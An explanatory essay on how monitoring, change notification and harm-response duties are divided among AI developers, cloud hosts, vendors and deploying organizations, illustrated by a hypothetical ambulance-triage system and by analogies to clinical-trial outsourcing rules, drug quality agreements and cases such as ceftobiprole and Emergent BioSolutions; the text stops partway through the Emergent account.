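# Dividing Safety Responsibility Among AI Developers, Vendors and Deploying Organizations

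## The parties in an AI supply chain and the duties to be divided

An AI supply chain is the set of organizations whose work goes into one AI system in use. One firm trains a model, other firms build products on it, and the organization that deploys a product may have had no part in making either. The duties to be divided include noticing failures, warning the other organizations about changes that could cause them, and stopping the damage when they occur. Contracts and laws can assign each duty in advance.

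*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single organization, often a single researcher, used to build a machine-learning model from start to finish. The question of how to divide safety duties therefore hardly arose. Firms first paid outsiders to label data, then began outsourcing training once researchers had learned to adapt existing models to new tasks. Outsourcing sped up after 2022 because general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many systems, spared most businesses the cost of training their own. Hopkins and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy specialization, and it probably is. But separate companies need to agree beforehand who tells whom what, whereas teams inside one company can sort out a shared fault by talking to each other.

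### An ambulance service and its suppliers

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an ambulance service has more emergency calls than crews. A call handler types in what the caller reports, software assigns the call a priority, and dispatchers send crews in that order. If the software ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle, the heart attack patient waits longer for a crew.

The ambulance service bought the software from a vendor that never trained a model. The software sends the text of each call, along with the vendor's instructions, to a general-purpose model that a developer trained. It reaches that model through a cloud host, a company that runs other firms' models on its own computers and charges for their use. The ambulance service is the deploying organization because it uses the system in its own work, and the patient is the affected person.

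| Party | What it knows | What it can change | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and which failures it found | The model: it can release a new version or retire an old one | The cloud host |
| Cloud host | Who sends requests and how many; for some models, their text | Which models it offers, on what settings and terms | The developer and the vendor |
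| Vendor | Its own instructions, ranking rules and test results | Those instructions and rules, and its choice of model and host | The cloud host and the ambulance service |
| Ambulance service | The calls, local conditions, and what crews found on arrival | How far staff rely on the ranking, and whether they use it at all | The vendor |
| Patient | The symptoms, and how long the ambulance took | Nothing | None of the firms in the chain |

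*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uneven spread of knowledge in general terms. Developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use the models. Vendors, which the paper calls "deployers", are often smaller and technically weaker than developers, yet they adapt the models to the settings where harm happens. The organization that uses the product understands best what a failure would cost, but may not have been told about the failures the developer found.

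The developer's requirements partly determine what the host can see. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, most models there do not require human review of customers' text, but Anthropic requires it for access to three of its recent Claude models. AWS keeps those models' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, while Anthropic receives none of the text. Customers must turn on this setting to use the models unless they have qualified for an exemption. If the ambulance vendor chose one of these models, the host could hold descriptions of medical emergencies for a month, and Anthropic, which understands the model best, could not see them. The vendor would be the one to turn on the setting, and the ambulance service would depend on the vendor to tell it.

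Each contract in the supply chain binds only neighboring parties, so the ambulance service has a contract with its vendor but may well have none with the developer whose model ranks its calls. Even the vendor may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a firm building on a hosted model has a direct contract with the cloud provider but not necessarily with the model's developer, although hosts do sometimes refer customers to the developer's own terms. Without a contract between them, the ambulance service has no contractual right to the developer's test results, even if the developer knows that its new model version handles reports of breathlessness badly, and the developer has no contractual right to ask how patients fared.

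A small vendor also cannot expect to write the missing clauses itself. A large AI provider depends very little on any one customer, while each customer may depend on the provider for the core of its product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes providers as typically offering take-it-or-leave-it contracts, reserving the right to change or withdraw a service at will, and disclaiming accountability for what happens through its use. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

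### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organization cannot "see" along its own supply chain. An organization generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with in turn. Beyond that, it often knows nothing about the firms involved or the data passing between them.

In the ambulance case, the vendor is one step from the service, the host is two steps away, and the developer is three. The service and the developer may therefore not know of each other. They are the two organizations least likely to, even though they have the most useful knowledge, the developer about the model and the service about the patients.

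Knowing a firm's name is also of little help in assigning duties. More than one firm in the chain can add to a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the end user normally does not see. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organization can see only its own contribution. Suppose the host adds a safety instruction against giving medical judgments and the vendor adds an instruction to rank calls by medical urgency. The model works from both instructions, but neither firm has read the whole prompt.

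Hopkins and colleagues formalize the idea by representing a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a component (a model or a dataset) and an arrow runs from each component to any other that draws on it. A component's owner knows its ancestors up to *m* steps back, and the arrows among them. An interaction between ancestors further back than *m* is a "hidden interaction". In their example, a firm adapts a base model with a dataset, unaware that the dataset shares material with the base model's own training data. The adapted model can then be overconfident on just the overlapping material. If the ambulance vendor retrained the model on purchased call transcripts, it could have this problem without knowing to watch for it or having any way to find out.

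Assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how it was developed and where it is used, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many supply chains no one knows enough about both. Reed and colleagues add that a supplier may withhold information about a risk for commercial reasons, but it may also have created a risk unknowingly, or the risk may arise from the interaction of two suppliers' components and appear only in use. Disclosure clauses help with commercial secrecy but do little about risks that no supplier has noticed.

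How far an organization can see along its supply chain is less fixed than the metaphor of a horizon suggests. An ambulance service, for example, can require its vendor to name the host, the developer and the model version before it signs a contract. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could vet their customers as banks do, and that firms could trace data flows along the chain. They also warn that vetting reaches only a step or two, and that the chain may change from one use to the next. Organizations that do not know of each other also cannot agree on how to divide the work, a problem Cobbe and colleagues raise about data-protection law but which applies to any agreement to share duties.

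### What the maps of real chains show

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to chart these relationships. They started from 36 large model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. These relationships involved about 9,700 organizations. After they dropped organizations that appeared only once or twice and cleaned the remaining data, 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links were left.

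Some of those links form chains like the ambulance service's. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The best-connected 10% of companies hold about 80% of all companies' relationships in the network, and about 85% of those that concern AI models. A vendor looking for a model or a host therefore has the same few firms to choose from as everyone else, which fits the account of take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

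These figures count relationships and don't directly measure revenue or market share. The search began with the big providers, so it was bound to find them at the centre. About 80% of the links rest on a single document. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The extraction therefore looks sound, and the gaps are in what companies publish. For example, a contract between a regional ambulance service and a small software firm would never make the news.

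Chains can also grow longer at the model end. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models for others to adapt, and linked each adapted model to its parent. They found sprawling family trees in which model descriptions tend to get shorter with each generation and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A vendor that picks a model several generations down may therefore have less documentation than it needs. This evidence concerns openly published models. A vendor that rents a developer's flagship model through a host has a different problem, which is access.

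Outsiders see even less of the supply chain. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to read 9,821 annual reports of UK listed companies. Of the 1,561 reports from 2025, 45.2% described the company's own use of AI, but only 19.2% mentioned an outside AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, while 65 indicated reliance on a third party without naming it. These counts are rough, because about a third of the passages the model marked as mentioning a supplier did not do so according to human labels. A company may also know who its supplier is but leave it out of a report for shareholders, so the figures are weak evidence of how much companies know about their own supply chains. They do suggest that a patient, journalist or regulator who starts from public filings will usually be unable to reconstruct the chain.

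### Monitoring, change notification and harm response

Monitoring means watching a running system for faults and harm. For the ambulance service, this includes comparing the priority the software gave each call with what the crew found at the scene. The service has the crews' findings but the vendor does not, so the vendor would not learn that a stroke had been given the wrong priority unless the service sent it those records.

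Change notification means telling the other parties about a change that may alter how the system behaves. An update to a model can break products built on it, and Hopkins and colleagues show why the firms downstream cannot always repair them. They call control "dispersed" when a change upstream has effects that no adjustment downstream can undo. The vendor may rewrite its instructions for a month without getting the old rankings back, which leaves it only the choice of finding another supplier. Firms downstream also have to notify those upstream. If the ambulance service starts using the software to schedule routine hospital transfers, the vendor needs to know, because it tested the product for a different use.

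Harm response is what the parties do once the system has hurt someone or is about to. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it before it occurs. In the ambulance case, halting means immediately going back to ranking calls by hand. Correcting means finding and fixing the cause, which may be in the model, the vendor's rules or the way call handlers type. Someone also has to report the event to the authorities and tell the patient's family. The ambulance service can halt the harm within minutes but usually cannot correct its cause, while the developer's position is nearly the reverse.

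### Four meanings of "responsible"

When a contract makes one party "responsible" for one of these duties, the word can have at least four meanings. The party may have to do the task. It may have to answer for the task to a regulator, which is close to what Cobbe and colleagues call accountability. They use the term to mean giving an account of one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. The party may have to oversee whoever does the task and check that it gets done. Or it may have to pay if the task isn't done and someone gets hurt.

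The four mostly go together in a firm that builds and uses its own software, but in a supply chain each can fall to a different party. Suppose the developer, like Anthropic on Bedrock, grants access only on condition that the host reviews prompts and outputs, and suppose the review has to catch dangerous rankings as well as misuse. For several weeks the host's reviewers miss that the software gives low priority to callers who describe chest pain in a regional dialect, and a patient dies. The host's staff were doing the task. Oversight fell to the developer, which had set the condition and could check whether the host met it. The regulator asks the vendor for an explanation because the vendor put the ranking product on the market. The patient's family sues the ambulance service, the only party it has dealt with, and the service pays, at least at first.

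A more usual arrangement would have the vendor monitor while the service oversees the monitoring, is accountable for it and pays. Even then, the service can oversee only what it has a contractual right to inspect. It can ask for the vendor's test results if it negotiated that right, but it has no agreement with the host that would give it access to the host's review records. If the contract's only sentence on the matter is that the vendor "is responsible for monitoring", the vendor can read it as a promise to run some checks, while the service reads it as a promise to cover the damages.

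## What can be handed over and what stays: sponsors and contract research organizations

Drug regulators faced the ambiguity in the word "responsible" long before AI vendors did, because a company that wants to sell a new drug often pays someone else to run the trial. The company is usually the trial's sponsor, which means it takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. Doctors known as investigators treat the participants at hospitals and clinics, which are called sites. The sponsor may also hire a firm called a contract research organization (CRO) to do some or all of its trial work.

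Much of that work is monitoring, which in a trial means sending people to the sites to check that investigators follow the protocol (the trial's written plan), keep accurate records and report harm to patients. In the United States the sponsor must also choose qualified investigators and promptly warn them and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about significant new risks. The sponsor can hire a CRO to do nearly all of this. The main American rule and the main international one differ, at least on paper, on whether the sponsor still answers for the work it hands over.

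### The American regulation and the international guideline

In the United States, *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* (2001), section 312.52 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a sponsor to transfer responsibility for any or all of its obligations to a contract research organization if it describes the transfer in writing. A sponsor that transfers only some obligations must describe each one, while a sponsor that transfers all of them can use one general statement. Any obligation the written description leaves out "shall be deemed not to have been transferred" (LegalFix, *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*, a reprint of the regulation).

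If a CRO fails to meet an obligation it has taken on, the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor, according to the second half of the regulation, which Kenneth Getz of Tufts University quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *Ominous Clouds Over Outsourcing* (2010). FDA rules also require a sponsor applying to begin a trial to name the CRO and list the obligations it has transferred, or to state that it has transferred all of them.

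The international guideline on good clinical practice comes from the ICH, a council in which drug regulators and industry associations agree on common technical standards. The guideline is in its third revision, and the current consolidated version is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under section 3.6, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its trial-related activities but keeps "the ultimate responsibility" for them, including responsibility for protecting participants and for the reliability of the data.

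| | 21 CFR 312.52 | ICH E6(R3), section 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor can hand over | Responsibility for any or all obligations | Any or all activities, but not ultimate responsibility |
| What the parties must write down | Each obligation transferred, or one general statement if the CRO takes them all | The activities transferred, before work starts, with updates after significant changes |
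| Who holds whatever they leave out | The sponsor | The sponsor, or all the sponsors if there are several |
| Who answers for transferred work | The CRO, for what it assumed | Ultimately the sponsor |
| Subcontractors | No provision | The sponsor oversees important work that they do |

The guideline also sets out how the sponsor should exercise the responsibility it keeps. The sponsor should assess whether a contractor can do the work before hiring it, and should be able to see the contractor's procedures and performance figures. The contract should let the sponsor audit the contractor and let regulators inspect it, with direct access to records and premises. The contractor should tell the sponsor about incidents that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results. The sponsor can adjust how closely it monitors the contractor to the complexity and risk of the trial.

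The provision on subcontractors is the most obviously relevant to a long supply chain. If a CRO hires a laboratory, the sponsor must still ensure appropriate oversight of the laboratory's important work, even though the laboratory is two steps away. A similar rule for the ambulance service's software would make one party responsible for the cloud host and the developer as well as the firm it hired directly.

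In practice the two rules are closer than their wording suggests. In *Sponsors need to maintain robust oversight of CROs* (Eglovitch, 2022), Paula Katz, a lawyer who used to work in the FDA's compliance office, says sponsors are ultimately responsible under the FDA's regulations for what their contractors do. Her view is hard to derive from section 312.52 alone, which allows responsibility itself to be transferred, but it fits the FDA's behavior. The agency has continued to send sponsors warning letters over work that CROs did for them.

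### Duties that nobody wrote down

Suppose a sponsor hires a CRO to visit sites and check patients' records, the contract doesn't mention how the sites store the drug, and a batch spoils in a warm cupboard. Under either rule, checking the storage was the sponsor's job, so nobody has to work out what the two companies would have agreed if they had thought of it.

Lawyers call a rule like this a penalty default. It puts the burden of a gap on the party best able to fill it, to encourage that party to do so. The sponsor knows the protocol and decides what to outsource, so it can usually list the tasks more easily than anyone else. Under the American rule it also gains a good deal by listing them, because the CRO then answers to the FDA for each task on the list. This gives the CRO a reason to read the list closely and strike out anything it does not intend to do.

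Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor gains less from a careful list of transferred duties, since it stays ultimately responsible either way. The list still keeps the contractor from denying that it took on a duty, and probably gives the sponsor a better claim for breach of contract if the contractor fails to perform it. But a sponsor that cares only about what the regulator might do to it has less reason to be thorough.

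The American rule has its own weakness. A sponsor that transfers all its obligations to a CRO can say so in a general statement instead of listing them. This leaves no gap on paper, but neither company has had to work out who will do each task. The CRO needs that detail most, and a small CRO with one large client may not be in a position to insist on it.

Neither default gives the contractor much reason to point out a gap. If a CRO's lawyer notices that the draft contract omits drug storage, the CRO risks nothing with the regulator by staying silent, because the duty stays with the sponsor. Speaking up might win the CRO more paid work, or it might mean doing more work for the same fixed fee.

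The defaults also do little about vague clauses such as "responsible for monitoring", which may or may not cover the temperature of a cupboard. The American requirement to describe each obligation ought to discourage such clauses, and the FDA sometimes cites companies under it. RegDataLab's *FDA Inspection 558588* records a single citation against Acusphere, a Massachusetts company, in January 2009, for breaching the first paragraph of section 312.52. The FDA classed the inspection as requiring no regulatory action, so Acusphere faced little or no penalty.

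The guideline has a separate default for trials with more than one sponsor. The sponsors should sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities, and any responsibility it does not assign lies with all of them. If two universities and a company sponsor a trial together and forget to settle who reports unexpected deaths, a regulator can turn to any of the three, and none can use the contract as an excuse. This gives every sponsor a reason to want the agreement complete. It is less useful when a patient dies, because each sponsor can assume that another is filing the report. Making all the sponsors responsible mainly helps the regulator afterwards, whereas under a default that names one party, that party knows beforehand that the job is its own.

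Both rules depend on having a sponsor who remains responsible for any duty that isn't handed over. In the ambulance case, if no contract assigns the task of comparing the software's rankings with what the crews found, nobody is responsible for it unless a law makes someone responsible.

### Ceftobiprole

The antibiotic ceftobiprole works against MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many common drugs. The Swiss company Basilea licensed it in February 2005 to Cilag, part of the American group Johnson & Johnson (J&J). According to Basilea (2010), the FDA later noted that the agreement had transferred all rights and responsibilities for the trials to J&J's research company, which was the sponsor. Basilea was due payments as the drug progressed, so its income depended on whether clinics it did not supervise kept proper records.

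J&J applied for approval in 2007. According to Invigoblog's *Basilea Vindicated* (2009), the FDA sent an encouraging letter in March 2008 but made approval "subject to clinical site inspections". The inspections went badly, and in November 2008 the FDA declined to approve the drug for the time being, citing J&J's "failure to ensure proper monitoring of the studies", according to PharmaTimes' *FDA warns J&J over ceftobiprole trial violations* (2009). It asked J&J for a new audit plan to address "deficiencies in contract research organisation monitoring". So the FDA already believed something had gone wrong at the CRO, and it addressed the complaint to J&J as the sponsor.

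In Europe, the expert committee that advises on new medicines had just recommended approving ceftobiprole. The European Medicines Agency then took the unusual step of halting the process until inspectors had visited the trial sites, as Bionity's *European CHMP adopts negative opinion on ceftobiprole* describes. In February 2009, Basilea started arbitration against J&J over the delays.

The FDA sent J&J a warning letter on August 10, 2009, listed in FDA's *Warning Letters* under the subject "Sponsor". The FDA had tried to black out anything in the published version that would identify the drug or the other companies, but J&J confirmed that the letter was about ceftobiprole. The Center for Health Journalism's *Drug maker bends space-time continuum!* (2009) describes what J&J's monitoring missed. Site staff had recorded giving infusions to two patients in different places at the same moment.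 Some had used a single-dose vial for several patients. Nine patients who should have started treatment on the same day waited up to 11 days, which in the FDA's view put them at greater risk of sepsis and death.

The letter also describes a failure that no clause assigning the task of monitoring would have prevented. Before the trial, a monitor visited one doctor and reported that the doctor was "not recommended", partly for failing to complete regulatory paperwork. The doctor became an investigator anyway, because whoever made the selection either did not read the report or overruled it. Preventing this would have required a duty to act on the monitor's findings.

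On December 4, 2009, the Irish CRO ICON announced that it too had received a warning letter. The letter concerned two studies, run between 2004 and 2006, of an antibiotic for complicated skin infections, and followed a similar letter to the client (ICON, 2009). ICON did not name the client or the drug. PharmaTimes' *ICON gets FDA warning over antibiotic study management* (2009) called J&J and ceftobiprole "the most likely candidates", because the dates matched those in J&J's letter and J&J had reportedly outsourced the late-stage trials to ICON. Later trade reports treated the connection as settled. CenterWatch (2010) named J&J as the client, and Pink Sheet's *J&J-Sponsored Antibiotic Trial Cited In Second Warning Letter* named the drug. The FDA heavily censored the published version of ICON's letter, so the link rests on inference by the press, but it is very probably right.

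Pharmafile's *ICON sees revenues rise in 2009* (2010) lists the main failings in the FDA's letter to ICON as failure to ensure proper monitoring and failure to ensure that the sites followed the trial plan. J&J's letter had the same two headings. If the article is right, the FDA held each company responsible for the same breakdown instead of splitting the fault between them. ICON, the CRO, was responsible because it had assumed the work, and J&J was responsible because it was the sponsor.

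In December 2009 the FDA again refused approval and, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review, recommended two new trials. The European committee turned the drug down in February 2010 and confirmed the refusal in June, after J&J asked it to reconsider (European Medicines Agency, *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Zeftera (ceftobiprole)*, 2010). The committee thought the results pointed to a benefit for patients, but it could not tell how far to trust them because some sites had broken the rules of good clinical practice.

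In November 2010 an arbitration tribunal in the Netherlands found that J&J had breached its license agreement and that the breach had caused the rejections. It awarded Basilea about $130 million for missed payments, other damages and interest. J&J pointed out that the tribunal had dismissed several of Basilea's other claims, according to WHYY's *J&J ordered to pay Swiss biotech $130 million*. Basilea's finance chief told WHYY that he would rather have had a drug on the market in 2008. Basilea took ceftobiprole back, ran new trials and won FDA approval in 2024, after further delays that BioSpace's *Basilea Wins FDA Approval for Antibiotic Ending 15-Year Regulatory Quest* attributes to Basilea itself.

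The rules on transferring obligations determined who received the warning letters, but they did not help Basilea, which had handed over the trials entirely and still lost years of sales. Basilea recovered money only because it had a contract with the sponsor and could show a breach. Neither the patients who might have needed the antibiotic nor the nine whose treatment started late had such a contract.

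### One contractor, many sponsors

A CRO usually works for several sponsors at once, so its failures can affect all of them. Semler Research, a CRO in Bangalore, India, tested generic drugs by giving them to volunteers and comparing the resulting blood levels with those from the original brand. FDA inspectors found evidence that volunteers' samples had been swapped and manipulated. In April 2016 the agency announced that it would not accept Semler's studies and told the companies that had relied on them to repeat the work elsewhere. That July the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending medicines whose approval was based on Semler's data.

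The sponsors had to repeat the studies even though the misconduct took place inside their CRO. This is because a sponsor remains responsible for work it contracts out. A drug company asks the regulator to rely on its data, so if the data turn out to be worthless, the company has no valid application, whatever its contract with the CRO says. It may be able to sue the CRO for the cost of repeating the studies, but a CRO that has just lost the trust of regulators on two continents may not be able to pay.

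The case also shows a limit of sponsor oversight. Retained responsibility gave each sponsor a reason to be careful, but a sponsor could audit only its own study. If it found one odd set of blood results, it might reasonably have put them down to chance or a clerical error, and it had no right to check its competitors' studies for the same problem, as a regulator could.

### Careful sponsors and relaxed contractors

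The usual argument for leaving responsibility with the sponsor is that it has the most to lose. The sponsor chooses the CRO, sets the budget and needs the approval, so if it also answers for the result, it will choose well and monitor the work. Getz gave some support for this in Applied Clinical Trials, listing the precautions that sponsors typically take, including regular site audits, weekly project meetings and written plans for escalating problems. He also cited studies by his own center at Tufts in which heavy use of CROs was associated with faster trials of comparable quality, judged by measures such as errors per patient record form.

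These findings make it hard to argue that outsourcing ruins trials. They are less useful as evidence about responsibility, because sponsors kept at least some of it in both the outsourced and in-house trials, so there was no comparison group that had given it up completely. Getz was also arguing against new regulation at the time. Errors on forms are a rather narrow measure of quality, since a site can fill in a form without errors for an infusion that never happened.

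Regulators were less optimistic. In the same article, Getz reported the FDA's worry that sponsors were transferring responsibilities to CROs "and then forgetting about them". Later cases suggest that this worry was at least sometimes justified. In 2015 the FDA warned AB Science, a French drug company, about its conduct as a sponsor. CenterWatch quotes the FDA as finding that inadequate monitoring had left investigators' failures to report serious side effects uncorrected, and as suspecting that the CRO's monitors were not qualified. In 2022 the lawyers in Eglovitch described weak oversight of CROs as a common theme in warning letters to sponsors. *US FDA warning letter spells out expanded access duties* (Serebrov, 2024) reports that a 2024 letter concerned, among other things, a sponsor's overreliance on a CRO.

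Warning letters show that some sponsors neglect work they know they will have to answer for, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because the FDA doesn't send them about trials that went well. They are also rare, and Mintz's *FDA Issues Warning Letter to Corporate Sponsor of Clinical Trial* (2018) called the one to AB Science noteworthy for that reason. Their rarity might mean that most sponsors are careful, or that most careless sponsors never receive one. If most careless sponsors never do, the threat of a letter would be too remote to change much.

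One objection to always blaming the sponsor is that a CRO can then do the minimum and leave the sponsor to find the mistakes. The American rule should prevent this, since it exposes the CRO to the same action as a sponsor. The rule dates from March 1987, according to *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026) in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. But the FDA did not send a letter citing a CRO for duties that a sponsor had delegated to it until late 2009, when it wrote to ICON. Two years earlier, after misconduct in trials of the antibiotic Ketek, the FDA had sent a warning to the sponsor, Aventis, but not to PPD, the CRO that had worked on the trials.

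ICON responded to its FDA letter as if being directly answerable mattered to it. Pharmafile reported that its chief executive told investors the company had begun a review of its quality processes and would spend significantly on quality during 2010. This is one company's statement to its shareholders, and ICON may have been thinking more of nervous clients than of the FDA. Still, ICON had been under contract to its client for years, and by its own account it started the review because of the letter.

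On this evidence, the objection is a good one if only the sponsor is responsible, but it is much weaker if the contractor is responsible too. Two responsible parties may each rely on the other, as the joint sponsors might. The American rule reduces this risk by requiring a written division of the work, so that the CRO at least knows which tasks it cannot leave to someone else. The ICH guideline addresses the sponsor's side by making the selection and oversight of contractors duties in themselves and by requiring the sponsor to follow up promptly on problems that come to light. A sponsor bound by the guideline would have had to explain why a doctor whom its own monitor had rejected was treating patients, even if it had hired the best CRO available.

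## Quality agreements: writing down who does what

Drug companies also pay outside firms to make the drugs they sell. American law lets a trial sponsor transfer its obligations to a CRO in writing, but a company that hires a manufacturer can delegate only the work and keeps its legal obligations. The two firms can divide the work in a quality agreement, a document separate from their commercial contract. The main American text on these agreements is the FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), a nonbinding guidance document.

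### Owners and contract facilities

The FDA uses "owner" for a manufacturer that hires out some of its work, and "contract facility" for any firm that performs a manufacturing operation on an owner's behalf. Manufacturing includes packing, storage, labeling and testing, so a laboratory hired only to test is a contract facility too. A supermarket that buys finished painkillers to sell as its store brand is not an owner. A contract facility that hires a subcontractor can be the owner in that relationship, so a long supply chain can have a quality agreement between each firm and the one it hires.

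Both parties must follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the federal rules on matters such as clean premises, tested ingredients and accurate records. A drug made in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

The agreement should assign each activity that the rules cover to the owner, the contract facility or both. The FDA wants the parties to settle who maintains the equipment, who tests the ingredients, who investigates a failed test and how the two firms' staff will contact each other. The owner should have the right to audit the facility, routinely and when it suspects a problem. It should also share what it knows about making the product, and the facility should report what it learns in production. Another large part of the agreement covers procedures for approving changes.

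Many factories work for several owners, so the FDA also wants the agreement to specify what the factory will tell each owner about faults that inspectors or auditors find there. A clause like that might have helped the clients of Semler Research, each of which could check only its own study.

The FDA recommends keeping the quality agreement separate from the commercial contract, or at least easy to detach from it, and leaving out prices, delivery terms, confidentiality and limits on liability. It doesn't explain why, but some practical reasons are fairly obvious. Inspectors may read the agreement, and a company can hand it over more readily if it doesn't contain prices. The FDA also wants each firm's quality staff to help write it, and they know more about manufacturing problems than about liability. If duties and money were in the same document, a factory might accept a lower price in exchange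 for a vaguer duty to clean a tank, and an inspector would then struggle to tell who was supposed to clean it.

But separation means a quality manager may accept a duty without knowing what the company would owe for failing at it, and the lawyer who negotiates that sum may not know how hard the duty is to meet.

The central rule is that the parties can assign tasks to each other but cannot delegate their legal responsibility to comply with CGMP, "through the quality agreement or any other means". The contract facility answers to the FDA for the work it does. The owner's own quality unit, the staff with authority over quality, must approve or reject what the facility produces. When two drug manufacturers write that one of them is "responsible" for cleaning, they are deciding who will clean. They can use the commercial contract to decide who pays for a failure, but no agreement between them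 determines whom the FDA will pursue.

The manufacturing regulations don't explicitly require the parties to write down how they divide the work, as the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Quality Agreement Guidance* (2016) points out. An owner also has less to gain from a careful list than a trial sponsor does under the American rule. The owner writes one to avoid finding out halfway through a production run that each firm thought the other was testing the water.

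### The European chapter

The EU requires a written contract for outsourced work. The European Commission's *Chapter 7 Outsourced Activities* (2012), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, divides duties between a "contract giver" and a "contract acceptor". The giver must assess the acceptor's competence before hiring it, supply the information it needs, and review its performance afterwards. The acceptor needs the giver's approval before it subcontracts any of the work, and the contract should let the giver audit the subcontractors as well. The chapter concerns manufacturers' duties to regulators and leaves their liability to consumers to other laws.

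According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, the company that certifies a batch of medicine should have a direct written contract with each site that made, tested or stored it. In exceptional cases, inspectors may accept a "chain of contracts" instead, where the companies are linked only through a middleman. The certifying company must then be able to read every contract in the chain, assess the arrangement and accept it in writing, make sure that someone audits all the parties, and approve any contract change before it takes effect.

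If the ambulance software were a medicine and its vendor were the company that certifies it, the vendor could not rent a model from a cloud host and leave the rest to the host. It would need a contract with the model's developer, or at least to see the contract between the developer and the host.

### Four ways to break the rules while following the agreement

The guidance includes several invented scenarios, based on patterns that FDA investigators often encounter. In the first, a factory makes an injectable drug with broken equipment, tarnished pipes and leaking seals. The quality agreement makes the owner responsible for maintenance, and the owner has neglected it. The FDA considers the factory in violation too, because it kept making the drug in those conditions when it could have stopped production.

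In the second scenario, a factory adds reclaimed powder to a prescription drug but doesn't mention it in the batch records, which should describe how it made each lot. If patients later fell ill, an investigator using those records would have no reason to suspect the powder. The law requires records of what the factory actually did, so the factory is in violation even if, as it argues, the records match the quality agreement. The owner could also be in violation for failing to oversee the factory's work.

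In the third, an owner sends samples to an outside laboratory, which repeatedly reports that they passed even though its own analyses showed that they failed. The owner's written procedure called for an audit of each contract facility every two years, but the owner had never audited this one. The FDA could cite the laboratory for the false results and the owner for failing to check on the laboratory. An audit might not have exposed the deception, but an auditor who compared the analyses with the reported results would have had a good chance of finding it.

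The fourth is the hardest on the contractor. A laboratory tests a newly approved drug using the method in the owner's FDA-approved application, as the quality agreement requires. Several results fall outside the permitted range, and repeat tests sometimes suggest that the drug's concentration varies too much. The laboratory investigates and blames its sample preparation, but it never identifies the specific problem and keeps using the method. It tells the FDA that it isn't responsible for investigating faults in the owner's method. The FDA might still find the laboratory in violation, because a laboratory must make sure its results are reliable no matter who designed the test. The FDA might also cite the owner, which should have been reviewing the results and monitoring the laboratory.

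The laboratory deserves some sympathy because it could not choose another method, but it was the party that saw the strange results. A vendor would be in much the same position if it tested its ambulance software with a developer's standard test and got a different score each time.

If a contractor is responsible even for a problem that the client agreed to fix, the manager of the factory in the first scenario can tell the client that carrying on would be illegal, which is hard for the client to dismiss. This argument works less well if the client can move its business to a less scrupulous factory, which is one reason for the owner to be responsible too. The rule may still seem unfair to the contractor, because the factory would lose income, and possibly the client, by stopping the line.

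The FDA does hold owners to their side of the rule. In a December 2025 warning letter, *Private Label Skin Care Inc*, it told the company that its own quality unit was responsible for approving or rejecting whatever its contract manufacturer supplied.

### The contaminated vaccine at Emergent BioSolutions

In July 2020 J&J agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions, an American contract manufacturer, $482 million to make the active material for its COVID-19 vaccine at a plant in Baltimore. AstraZeneca agreed that month to pay Emergent $174 million to make its vaccine in the same plant. The US government had recommended Emergent to both companies. These figures and much of what follows come from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by congressional staff who obtained the companies' internal emails.

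Emergent BioSolutions' *Manufacturing Services Agreement* (2020), its contract with J&J, divided the work fairly clearly. Emergent would maintain the plant at its own expense and prove that its cleaning methods worked. J&J would decide whether to use each batch in finished vaccine. The two companies would sign a separate quality agreement later. J&J could watch production and audit the plant, but only with advance notice and on dates both sides had agreed. Its auditors had to keep out of any area where Emergent was working for another customer.

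J&J and AstraZeneca both audited the plant in June 2020, before they signed these contracts. J&J's auditors found fault with the disinfection program and the plan for controlling viral contamination. Both companies accepted Emergent's proposed fixes. That same month, the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the company "ready to support commercial operations". In October, J&J's reviewers were still listing mold, floor damage and overcrowded equipment. J&J's executives decided in November to go ahead, although their head of regulatory compliance had warned them about Emergent's limited experience. In December, J&J lost about 30 million doses to microbial contamination and an equipment failure.

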